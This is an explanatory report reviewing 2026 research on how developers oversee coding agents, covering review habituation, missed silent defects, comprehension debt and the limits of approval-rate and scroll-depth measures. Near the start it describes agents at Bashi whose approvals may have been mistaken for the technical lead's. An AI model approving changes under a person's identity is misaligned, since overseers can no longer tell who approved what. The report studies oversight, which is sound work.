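Both engineers said review helped most when they tested the code against something outside the diff. One ran a test locally five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the automated checks. Both engineers found little value in reading a diff on its own or in confirming what the automated checks had already shown. These answers are only illustrations, because they come from two engineers whose manager was asking the questions.

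### Rotation, streak audits and separate accounts

*Habituation at the Gate* suggests three remedies. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's pull requests. They could have a second person audit long runs of approvals. They could also show reviewers how their approval rate has changed and what defects later appeared in the code. The researchers haven't tested any of these remedies.

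Rotating reviewers makes sense if repetition is the problem. But if reviewers mostly learn from experience when to trust an agent, a new reviewer would have to learn this again and might know the code less well. Moving reviewers between agents may not help much. Among reviewers who had worked with several agents, approvals rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, so any habit may carry over.

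A long run of approvals isn't suspicious in itself. If 90% of an agent's pull requests are good, a reviewer who judges every one correctly will approve any given ten in a row about 35% of the time. The audit is useful because a second inspection can reveal whether the reviewer approved something faulty. For that inspection to be informative, a second reviewer needs to look at the code afresh, without knowing that a colleague has approved it.

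Neither measure would have worked as intended at Bashi, because approvals from the accounts being rotated and audited might have come from agents. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from designated people, and letting only people change the rules. People would have to record their decisions through a channel that agents can't use. Manji also suggests occasionally asking reviewers what they read.

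Bashi hadn't put these proposals into practice when Manji wrote the paper, three days after the study ended. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product, and no auditor had assessed the approvals. Manji plans to disclose the approvals, because an auditor would otherwise take them for the technical lead's own decisions. Separate accounts would at least show whether a person or an agent had approved a change.

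## Whether people catch faults in work that looks finished

Approval records can't show whether reviewers let more faulty code through, because nobody knows in advance which real pull requests contain faults. In an experiment, researchers can plant faults and count how many of them reviewers find. Silent defects are the hardest to find because they pass the visible checks, and only reasoning, code reading or a targeted test reveals them. In the account lock, a counter that never resets after a successful login would be a silent defect if no test covered it. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, which was the most common concern.

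Dissanayake and colleagues studied how people look for such faults by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI and then watching 36 people program with an agent.

### What the interviews could and couldn't reveal

In interviews, the researchers asked 12 students and working professionals to recall times when they had accepted AI output without examining it carefully. Several had judged the work by whether it ran. One asked an agent to build something, checked a few functions and carried on without reading the code. Another looked at what the agent was doing only if the result didn't work, and a third scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked.

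An obvious failure could make them pay attention again. One interviewee went back to verifying after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. But people can describe only the lapses they later discovered, so interviews can't show how often people approve faulty work without finding out.

### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

For the experiment, the researchers recruited people aged 19 to 35 with at least basic Python skills. Each person completed six short tasks, such as totaling members' charges or merging overlapping class times. For each task, they read the requirements and asked the agent to write one function. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass a set of hidden tests before they could hand it in. The researchers told them these tests covered only basic functionality.

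The agent's first version of the code was one of three kinds:

- Correct code, which passed the tests.
- Code with a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case but still passed the tests.
- Code with a visible failure, which failed the tests and came with a comment exposing the problem. In one task, for instance, the function returned nothing at all.

Participants encountered each kind once in a first round of three tasks, saw how their solutions had done, and then encountered each kind again in a second round. After every task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

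### How many silent defects people fixed

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. Six people fixed both of theirs, 16 fixed one and 14 fixed none. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but the rules almost guaranteed this because they weren't supposed to hand in code that failed the tests.

People who missed a silent defect were usually confident in their solution, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for fixed solutions and 4.12 for unfixed ones, and the gap was almost as small in the second round. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 43.9% of practitioners said they would block an AI-written pull request if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. That policy would have stopped few of these faults, because most people who missed them had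 no serious doubts.

Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 when people fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on average, on the one they fixed. But people gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a fault may itself have made them feel thorough.

Skill in Python seemed to help. Self-described beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are very uncertain. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. Less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

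Success also depended heavily on the fault:

| Task | Silent defect | What exposes it | People who fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members who attend more than one class | A member who attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | Readings that arrive out of order | 4 of 12 |
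| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | An earlier request that appears later in the list | 5 of 11 |
| Combine duplicate tags | Separates tags such as "HIIT" and "hiit" | Tags that differ only in capital letters | 6 of 12 |
| Total members' charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

The overall figure of 39% therefore depends as much on the choice of faults as on the people. An experiment might have reported 8% if it had used only faults like the one in the class schedule, or 75% if it had used only faults like the one in billing. Confidence wasn't lower where faults were harder to catch. It averaged 4.08 on the class schedule, where almost everyone failed, and 3.83 on the tags, where half succeeded.

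### Where the checking broke down

The billing task shows what a successful check required. The function had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds too. With some invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charges of $40 and $10 | $50 | $50 |
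| An approved charge of $40 and a cancelled one of $15 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

The first test is generic and doesn't check refunds. The second takes more thought, because it tries one of the special cases in the requirements, but not the one the code gets wrong. Only the third exposes the fault. A developer could also find it by reading the code and noticing that nothing subtracts refunds.

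Even the third test works only if the person knows what the answer should be. Someone who sees "$40" might take it for the original charge, without realizing that the member should owe nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues found five cases, across all the tasks, in which people produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognize it.

To find out where people went wrong, the researchers went through their messages to the agent, test runs and edits. They counted how many attempts reached each step:

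| Step reached | First round (36 attempts) | Second round (35 attempts) | Both rounds (71 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognized the fault | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by inspecting and editing the code directly, which brings the total to 28.

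People accepted the passing tests without further checking in only six of the 71 attempts. The most common failure, in 23 attempts, was doing only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In another five, people investigated a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the fault. Four people knew about the fault but didn't manage to repair it.

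These counts depend partly on judgment. Two researchers who independently classified a sample of the messages and test code agreed 75% of the time. The records also can't show whether a participant silently considered refunds and wrongly concluded that the code handled them.

### Evidence that could change the decision

Running more checks helps only if at least one of them would come out differently when the code is wrong. A check like that provides diagnostic evidence about the fault. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that the billing function mishandles refunds. If correct code always passes a certain test, and faulty code passes it with probability q, then the probability of a fault after a pass is

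pq / (pq + 1 − p).

If p is 30%, the result depends entirely on q:

- The supplied example contains no refunds, so faulty code always passes it and q is 1. The probability stays at 30%, whether the developer runs the example once or 20 times.
- A test that catches the fault half the time has a q of 0.5. One pass lowers the probability to about 18%.
- Faulty code always fails the test with an equal charge and refund, so q is 0. One pass rules out this fault, though not others.

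Generic checks might reveal a crash when nothing else has tested the code. In this experiment, the required tests had already covered basic functionality, so repeating a similar check added little. In a session log, however, someone who reran the example five times would look more diligent than someone who tested a single refund.

One participant on the tags task noticed that the supplied example had no tags differing only in capital letters, tried some, and found that the code failed. Another pasted the instructions back to the agent and asked it to handle the edge cases (unusual inputs at the limits of what the code must handle). A third had the agent write the tests and then ran them. Delegating the tests can work, but the developer still has to know which cases they cover and whether the expected results are right.

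Passing an agent's own tests can be weak evidence that its code works. *FeatureArc (2026)*, a benchmark in which coding agents develop features over several stages, compared the agents' tests with a hidden set. When an agent's final tests passed, its code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, the share was 52.9% when the agent's tests passed and 47.9% when they failed. Even when the agent's tests exercised every stated criterion, 45% of the stages failed the hidden tests. After a stage that had gone wrong, only 24.5% of the stages that passed the agent's own tests also passed the hidden ones.

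People may also choose checks because they are easy. In the last of the three studies of web-searching agents by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, nine of the 12 participants checked parts with a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic, and people often missed errors elsewhere. If an agent has estimated a ticket price, checking its multiplication does not test the estimate. In the first study, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

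### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. The failure may have made them more careful with the next piece of code, and one success may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent.

These numbers are too small to support that conclusion firmly. Each person saw the three kinds of code in the same order in both rounds, so all 11 cases in the second group came from six people. If those six were worse at finding faults, they would have produced the same pattern. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks, but they call the result only suggestive.

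People fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the round's visible failure, so 50% was only a modest improvement, which is another reason for caution. Most of the contrast between the two groups comes from the other 11 defects, of which people fixed only one. People fixed 13 of the 35 defects in the two groups combined, or 37%, although Dissanayake and colleagues report 40% elsewhere in the paper. Both figures are close to 39%, so a visible failure made no overall difference to how many later silent defects people caught.

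### After feedback on missed faults

Participants improved much more between rounds, fixing 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them the results for their first three solutions. One participant had expected all three to be right. After learning that one had failed, this person suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on.

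Nearly everyone already did some extra checking in the first round, and people were no more likely to do it in the second. People's checks seem to have become better aimed, and they became better at understanding the results. When their own evidence exposed the fault, they overlooked it in 4 of 15 cases in the first round and 1 of 20 in the second. The improvement in recognizing faults was statistically significant, but the improvement in choosing relevant checks could have been chance.

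Feedback may not have caused all of this. Every participant received it, so there was no group without feedback to compare them with. By the second round, participants also had more practice with the software and this style of task. The three kinds of code also came in the same order each round, so someone who had failed the second task in the first round had a reason to distrust the second task in the next.

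Feedback didn't noticeably improve participants' sense of when they were right. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks was 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second, and they remained confident when they missed faults. Developers at work seldom get such prompt feedback, so they may improve less than these participants did.

### How far the results apply to real work

The tasks were single Python functions that the participants would never have to maintain. One participant said the stakes felt too low to justify much effort, and developers might look harder at code they are on call for. But the functions were far shorter than many agents' pull requests, and the researchers had warned participants that the tests were incomplete. One task in three contained a silent defect, which may have made participants more suspicious than they would be of an agent that usually gets things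 right. The researchers planted the faults, and those a current agent makes on its own could be easier or harder to find.

Dissanayake and colleagues also don't report how often people "corrected" code that was already right. A participant who distrusted everything might have caught more faults while wasting time on good code or even breaking it.

### Judging correct and incorrect assertions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured both kinds of mistake. In it, 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, judged assertions written by AI models. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether something is true, in this case about a function's result, and raises an error if it isn't. Participants saw a working function with an assertion and decided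 whether the assertion described the function correctly.

Participants rejected 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and 26.1% of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly.

The hardest example involved a function that lists the numbers two lists have in common, giving each number once. The incorrect assertion did not remove duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returned a single 1, but the assertion required two. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. As with the refund, the fault appears only for certain inputs, in this case lists with a repeated number.

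Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions like these. They often used a counterexample, an input for which the assertion would fail, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. This was true of 14 of the 18 judgments in which they rejected an assertion with the help of a counterexample. Silent defects may be so hard to catch partly because people tend to reach the test that would expose a fault after they suspect one, and code that looks finished gives them little reason to be suspicious.

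Adding a written explanation of the assertion didn't improve people's accuracy, even when the explanation was exact. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required seemed to do harm. People felt more confident with these than with no explanation, but they were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% with no explanation. The difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

Unlike Dissanayake and colleagues, Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that more experienced or more skilled programmers did better. The link with skill in Dissanayake and colleagues' smaller study may have been a fluke, given how few beginners and experts took part. Or skill may have mattered more in that study because participants also had to repair the code, while those in the larger study only had to judge an assertion.

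### Complexity and the AI label

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The other two experiments used short functions, so they seem to have been a fairly easy test of whether reviewers catch faults.

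The researchers also labeled some revisions as written by a person and others as written by AI, and found no clear effect on people's decisions. Yet in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 61.1% of practitioners said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests. The two studies looked at different kinds of decision, so these results don't directly contradict each other. Of the same practitioners, 55.2% accepted their own reasoning through critical cases as enough evidence when AI had written the code, compared with 28.5% when a person had. But when Dissanayake and colleagues watched people work, they found that people often skipped this reasoning or got it wrong.

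## How well developers understand code an agent wrote for them

Developers may later need to explain, repair or extend code that worked when they approved it. Three experiments published in 2026 tested what people understood after an AI system helped them write code. One used a coding agent, and the other two used chat assistants.

### Building a game with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web-based variation on tic-tac-toe. They randomly gave half the students a coding agent that edited their files. The other half got a chatbot limited to short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The researchers didn't tell the students they would later be asked questions about the code.

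Afterwards, each student answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets shown in the questions. An AI model tailored the questions to each student's code, and the researchers checked samples for errors.

| What the question asked | Correct, agent users | Correct, chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions, page elements and style rules are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
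| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged over the four types, agent users scored about 67% and chatbot users about 84%. Agent users were not much better than chance at recognizing their own code, but that is largely a test of memory, and people remember lines they typed. The 23-point gap between the groups in understanding what the code was for is more worrying.

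Both groups did about equally well at predicting the effects of a change, the task closest to what an approver does. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code. Both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong, so the questions weren't trivial. But with 27 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 points.

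Agent users also had more code to remember, with an average of 125 lines of JavaScript compared with 83. Their games were more complete, but adjusting for completeness didn't remove the gap in comprehension.

In a second task, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their games with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that better starting code raised agent users' scores by about 18 points and weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. The experiment didn't vary comprehension independently, so those figures are less certain than the comparison between the groups.

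Agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did. Across both groups, self-ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, by contrast, people were almost as confident when they missed a silent defect as when they fixed it. People may be better at judging whether they understand code than whether it is correct.

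### Students who reviewed each file

Agent users could accept edits file by file, accept them all at once, override them, or simply send another prompt, which accepted them automatically. Many students used more than one of these methods, so the groups below overlap:

| How students handled the agent's edits | Students | Average comprehension | Average score on an earlier web programming quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
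| Sent another prompt | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Rejected or rewrote edits | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| Accepted everything at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |

Students who accepted files individually understood more than those who let edits through automatically, but still less than the average chatbot user.

The students chose how to review, which weakens the case that reviewing improved their understanding. Those who went file by file already knew more about web programming. Based on the researchers' estimate of how much that knowledge mattered, it would explain about 6 of the 16 points between the top and bottom rows. Careful reviewing could explain the rest, but so could motivation, since a student who cares about the code may both review it and remember it. The groups are also tiny, and Balepur and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.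 An experiment to test whether reviewing improves understanding would have to assign review methods at random.

### Finding faults in written, generated and unseen code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) compared how well the same people understood code from different sources. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method by hand and produced another with an AI chat assistant, and both methods had to pass a set of tests. For a third method, they only read the description. The researchers varied which task went with which condition.

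The researchers then planted four faults in each participant's two solutions and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants searched for the faults by reading the code without running it.

| Source of the code | Faults found | Average time spent | Estimated time per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Produced with AI chat | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
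| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The estimates in the last column adjust for differences in experience, skill and task. People took about 22% less time per fault in code they had written than in code they had produced with AI, but the plausible range is 1% to 38%. The difference between AI-assisted and unseen code was clearer, with people taking 52% less time per fault in the AI-assisted code.

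Memory explains some of these results. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own work and 34% of those in AI-assisted work. Someone who remembers the original line can spot the change without working out what the line does.

On tasks this small, the AI assistant seems worth using. It saved about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute of reading later, although people missed 20% of the faults with it and 11.5% without it. They didn't obviously spend the saved time on extra checking. Screen recordings showed 27 participants running the supplied tests on AI-assisted code and 25 running them on their own code. In interviews, ten people admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially.

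Reviewers of a colleague's agent-written pull request are in much the same position as participants reading code they had not seen before. Those participants missed a third of the faults, even though they knew the code contained some. Of their 134 marks, 17 were false alarms, compared with 4 of 116 in AI-assisted code.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who pasted in more of the task description and kept more of the generated lines took longer to find each fault. This analysis was exploratory, like the comparison of review methods, and in both cases people chose how they worked.

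### Learning a new library with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how much people learn while AI helps them. The study came out of a research program at Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and had no obvious interest in an unfavorable result. In a randomized trial, 52 programmers completed two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

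Anthropic reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect is fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors, and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. If so, people who use AI get less practice at recognizing faulty code, a skill supervisors particularly need.

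Again, results varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who handed over all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. The groups were small and participants weren't randomly assigned to these methods, so the figures only suggest which methods are worth trying.

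Smaller studies have mixed results. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) observed ten experienced developers using Copilot. One passed 112 of 136 tests but couldn't explain the solution, while another passed only 31 but explained it well. Performance and understanding matched for the other eight. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, though a study that small could miss a moderate loss.

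The three main experiments used models much less capable than those in current coding agents. A better model needs less correction, so its users may engage less with the code. But it may also write code closer to what they expect, which would make the code easier to understand. Nobody has repeated these experiments with current agents on code that people have to maintain for months.

### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

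Comprehension debt is code that people have accepted before anyone can explain or safely change it. As with financial debt, the benefit comes first and the burden later. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, credits the term to Jason Gorman. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses "cognitive debt" to mean a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its system.

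Other writers use both terms more loosely. Oertel and colleagues, for example, also apply "cognitive debt" to a single developer who doesn't understand enough to do a particular task.

The two kinds of debt can occur separately. Suppose one developer thoroughly understands the agent's account lock and nobody else does. There is no comprehension debt, because someone can explain and change the code. But the team has little shared understanding of it, and that understanding will disappear if the developer leaves. Storey points out that no one has ever needed to understand a whole system. The team needs enough understanding among its members to make changes safely.

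### How the debt builds up and when people notice

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, most of them at large technology companies. Interviewees said agents produced code faster than anyone could review it. One said that a week's work used to be a few hundred lines and could now be 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading it. The code was also hard to follow. Agents tended to add new logic on top of old, and sometimes left behind duplicates and unused functions.

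These developers often knew they were taking a risk. One compared the generated code to a landmine but saw no choice but to keep going. The risk became a problem when they wanted to restructure the code and didn't know where to begin.

Ahmad found a similar delay in 621 diary entries by 207 students working on team projects. Some students accepted code in one two-week period and discovered in a later one that they couldn't modify it. Others asked the AI for help because they lacked knowledge, and couldn't detect its mistakes for the same reason. One student avoided the problem by rewriting generated code and checking that they understood it before using it.

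Cognitive debt is harder to notice because it involves what a whole team knows. Storey describes a student team that got stuck in the eighth week of a course, when simple changes began breaking other parts of the product. The students blamed messy code, but nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. Other warning signs include developers who are reluctant to touch some of the code, changes that have unexpected results, and newcomers who take a long time to become useful.

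AI can also replace conversations that used to spread knowledge. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, most participants said learning through AI tended to be shallower. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors now asked AI how to implement something and asked senior colleagues about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture. This saves the seniors time, but they may hear less about what the juniors are building.

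*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 articles and other sources, mostly by practitioners. A common theme was that developers' lack of understanding stays hidden while the code works and passes its tests, until something breaks or has to change. One writer estimated that a ten-minute repair could turn into a four-hour investigation if nobody understood the system. The review looked for discussions of lost understanding, and many of the accounts responded to an earlier post by Storey, so it can't show how common the problem is.

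Lyu and colleagues describe a debt that people take on knowingly, whereas many of the writers in this review describe one that builds up unnoticed. Both can happen in the same team. Each developer may know which changes they didn't read, while nobody tracks how much of the system no one can explain.

### The case for accepting code nobody has read

Developers have always depended on code they didn't fully understand. Tavantzis and colleagues acknowledge that developers used libraries and copied snippets long before generative AI. One of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed compared agents with compilers, which translate source code into machine code. Programmers distrusted compilers at first and wanted to check the machine code, but most eventually stopped writing it.

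The comparison has limits. A compiler translates from a precisely defined language, so the source code determines what the program should do. An instruction such as "Lock the account after five failed logins" leaves details unspecified, such as when to reset the count, and the agent has to decide them. Other interviewees in the same study said that an agent could give different results between runs, or change its behavior when the provider updated the model. Libraries are a closer comparison, but a popular library has maintainers who understand it and many users who report its faults, while newly generated code may have neither.

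Tests and specifications provide a stronger argument. In the billing task that Dissanayake and colleagues used, one test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault without anyone reading the function. A developer who writes tests like that understands what the code should do, even without knowing how it does it. Someone still has to notice which cases the tests miss, which requires understanding the tests instead of the code.

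Some developers propose "regenerative software", in which a team keeps the specifications and tests and has an agent rewrite the program whenever necessary. Another proposal is to let agents diagnose and repair code that people no longer understand, then check that existing features still work. Lyu and colleagues asked 80 people who build coding agents to rate 12 practices. Among the respondents, 67.1% rated regenerative software effective and 53.9% rated handing maintenance back to agents effective, the lowest figure for any practice. Their doubts carry some weight because people who build agents might be expected to favor them. Rewriting a program also wouldn't recover customer data that the previous version had corrupted.

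Agents could take over inspection as well. The case is already good for dangerous commands, since Claude Code's auto mode stopped far more of them than Anthropic's human testers did, though it sometimes wrongly treats an action as authorized by the user. Agents can also struggle to understand the code they would inspect, according to *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026). If they get better at this, people will have less reason to read every line but will still have to decide whether the change is what they wanted.

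### What each kind of approval requires

Much of this dispute comes from treating understanding as a single thing. An approver might need to know any of the following:

- Purpose: what the action or change is for. The account lock is meant to stop people from guessing passwords.
- Effects: what it does, including in unusual cases. The fifth failed login should lock the account, and a successful one should reset the count.
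- Design: how it works and fits with the rest of the system, such as where the software stores the count and what else uses it.
- Every line: what each part of the code does and why it is there.

Different approvals call for different combinations:

| Approval | Purpose | Effects | Design | Every line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | Yes | The main ones, especially any that are hard to undo | Yes | Not applicable |
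| One command | Yes | Yes, including what it reads, changes or sends | Rarely | Only if a script's effects can't be limited or checked another way |
| An allow rule | Yes | The worst that any permitted command could do | Rarely | Impossible, because the commands don't exist yet |
| A pull request for a short-lived prototype | Yes | The main ones, from running it | Rarely | No |
| A pull request for code the team will maintain | Yes | Yes, including unusual cases | Yes, by someone on the team | Only where tests can't rule out a serious fault |

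No experiment has tested this division, but it follows from what can go wrong at each step. A developer who misunderstands the design in a plan can end up with a week of unsuitable code. When the developer approves a routine command, understanding the software's design usually matters less than noticing that the command deletes a database.

Half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, but they weren't necessarily being careless. Someone who knows what a prototype does but not how it works may know enough to approve it. Not knowing how the code works would be a problem if it protected customers' accounts.

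Some of the practitioners whose writing Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed accept a shallower understanding of short-lived code. One says that authentication, payments, data deletion and database migrations need particularly strong human ownership. By that standard, the code for even a small account lock deserves a close reading, because it is part of authentication.

One proposal for code that will last is that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it goes live. That would prevent comprehension debt but not cognitive debt, since the same person could end up being the only one who understands the system. Storey recommends walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write, and warns against relying on AI-generated explanations instead. A team can have complete documentation for a system that none of its members could fully explain.

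## What approval speed, diff viewing and scroll depth can show

Quizzing developers about every change they approve would be impractical, but review tools can record how quickly someone approved a change, whether they opened the diff and how far they scrolled. Each of these is a proxy, an easily recorded stand-in for reading or comprehension, which are hard to observe. They can sometimes rule out a careful review, but they can't prove that one took place.

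They can also make a careful reviewer look careless, or the reverse:

| Measure | What the software records | Careful review may look careless because | Careless review may look careful because |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Approvals as a share of requests | Nearly all the agent's work was good | The reviewer refused a few requests at random |
| Approval speed | Time between the request and the answer | The reviewer already knew the change | The window sat idle |
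| Diff viewing | Whether someone opened the diff, or how long each file was on screen | The reviewer read the diff in another program | The reviewer opened the diff and didn't read it |
| Scroll depth | The lowest point that appeared on screen | The code that mattered was near the top | The reviewer jumped straight to the end |
| Comments | How many the reviewer left, or how long they were | There was nothing to criticize | The comments were about style, or an agent wrote them |
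| Gaze | Where the eyes rest and how they move | The reviewer looked away to think | The reviewer looked at the code while thinking about something else |

### Approval rate

Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 requests, and 30 of them deserve refusal. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 3% at random, without reading any, also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one of the 30 bad requests and blocks about 29 harmless ones.

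Someone who knows how many requests were bad can use the approval rate to calculate the most a reviewer could have caught. A reviewer who approved 99% of the 1,000 requests refused ten, so they caught at most a third of the 30 bad ones. This calculation isn't possible in ordinary work, where nobody knows how many requests were bad.

Approval rates are easier to compare when everyone sees a similar mix of good and bad work. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, where 55 students in a programming course worked on the same problem with a tool that suggested one line of code at a time. The researchers had the tool occasionally suggest a line that didn't fit, such as one that lowered a counter the student needed to raise. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the tab key also tended to accept a larger share of the bad ones, with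 a correlation of 0.73.

Part of that correlation is inevitable, because a student who accepts everything also accepts every bad suggestion. The result still suggests that many of the students who accepted a lot weren't choosing carefully. But the same comparison could mislead a company whose developers use different agents for different work, because the developer with the highest approval rate might just have the best agent.

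People may also change a suggestion after approving it. On average, students accepted 17.1 suggestions with the tab key and left them alone, and accepted another 17.7 that they immediately edited. Both would look like plain acceptance in a log that recorded only the keypress.

### Approval speed

Software can measure approval speed from the moment a request appears to the moment someone answers it. A short time limits how much the person can have read. If they read at most r lines a second and spend t seconds on a diff of n lines, then

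share of the diff read ≤ r × t / n.

Reading a 600-line diff at one line a second takes ten minutes. A developer who approves it after 20 seconds can have read at most 20 lines at that speed, or 3.3% of the diff, even if the log shows a scroll depth of 100%.

One line a second is a realistic pace for reading code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed Python files. On average, they looked at one 25-line passage for about 25 seconds in total, and at a more complicated six-line passage for about 15. An upper limit has to allow for faster readers. At five lines a second, which is closer to skimming, the developer could have seen 100 of the 600 lines, or 17%.

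The limit applies only to reading done during the timed period. A developer who watched the agent write the code, or who reviewed an earlier version that morning, may know far more of it than anyone could read in 20 seconds. Reading 3.3% may also be enough. If 580 of the 600 lines are an automatically generated package list, the developer may have read the 20 that matter.

A long approval time doesn't show that a developer read the diff, because they may have opened it and walked away. With pull requests, much of the recorded time may be spent waiting in a queue. Software could exclude time when the keyboard and mouse are idle, but that would also exclude time spent reading or thinking without touching either.

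A longer decision doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants decided faster when they were told the combined effect of an agent's actions, and their comprehension scores didn't fall. A redesigned display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also sped up correct rejections. If a company changes its approval screen, it can't treat a later fall in decision times as evidence that people are checking less.

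The students in Hutchison and colleagues' study took an average of 12.2 seconds to respond to a suggestion, with individual averages from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds. Those who took longer accepted fewer of the bad suggestions, but the correlation was only −0.26, which could be due to chance in a group of 55. Hutchison and colleagues point out that a quick response can come from an expert who recognizes a bad suggestion at once, and a slow one from a beginner struggling to understand it. They conclude that no single measure reliably shows whether someone is thinking critically about a suggestion.

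Approval speed may be more useful for spotting a change across many reviews. At the software company Salesforce, code volume grew by about 30% as developers adopted AI tools, and pull requests regularly passed 20 files and 1,000 lines. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that the time spent reviewing the largest pull requests nevertheless leveled off or fell. They took this as a sign that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with the changes.

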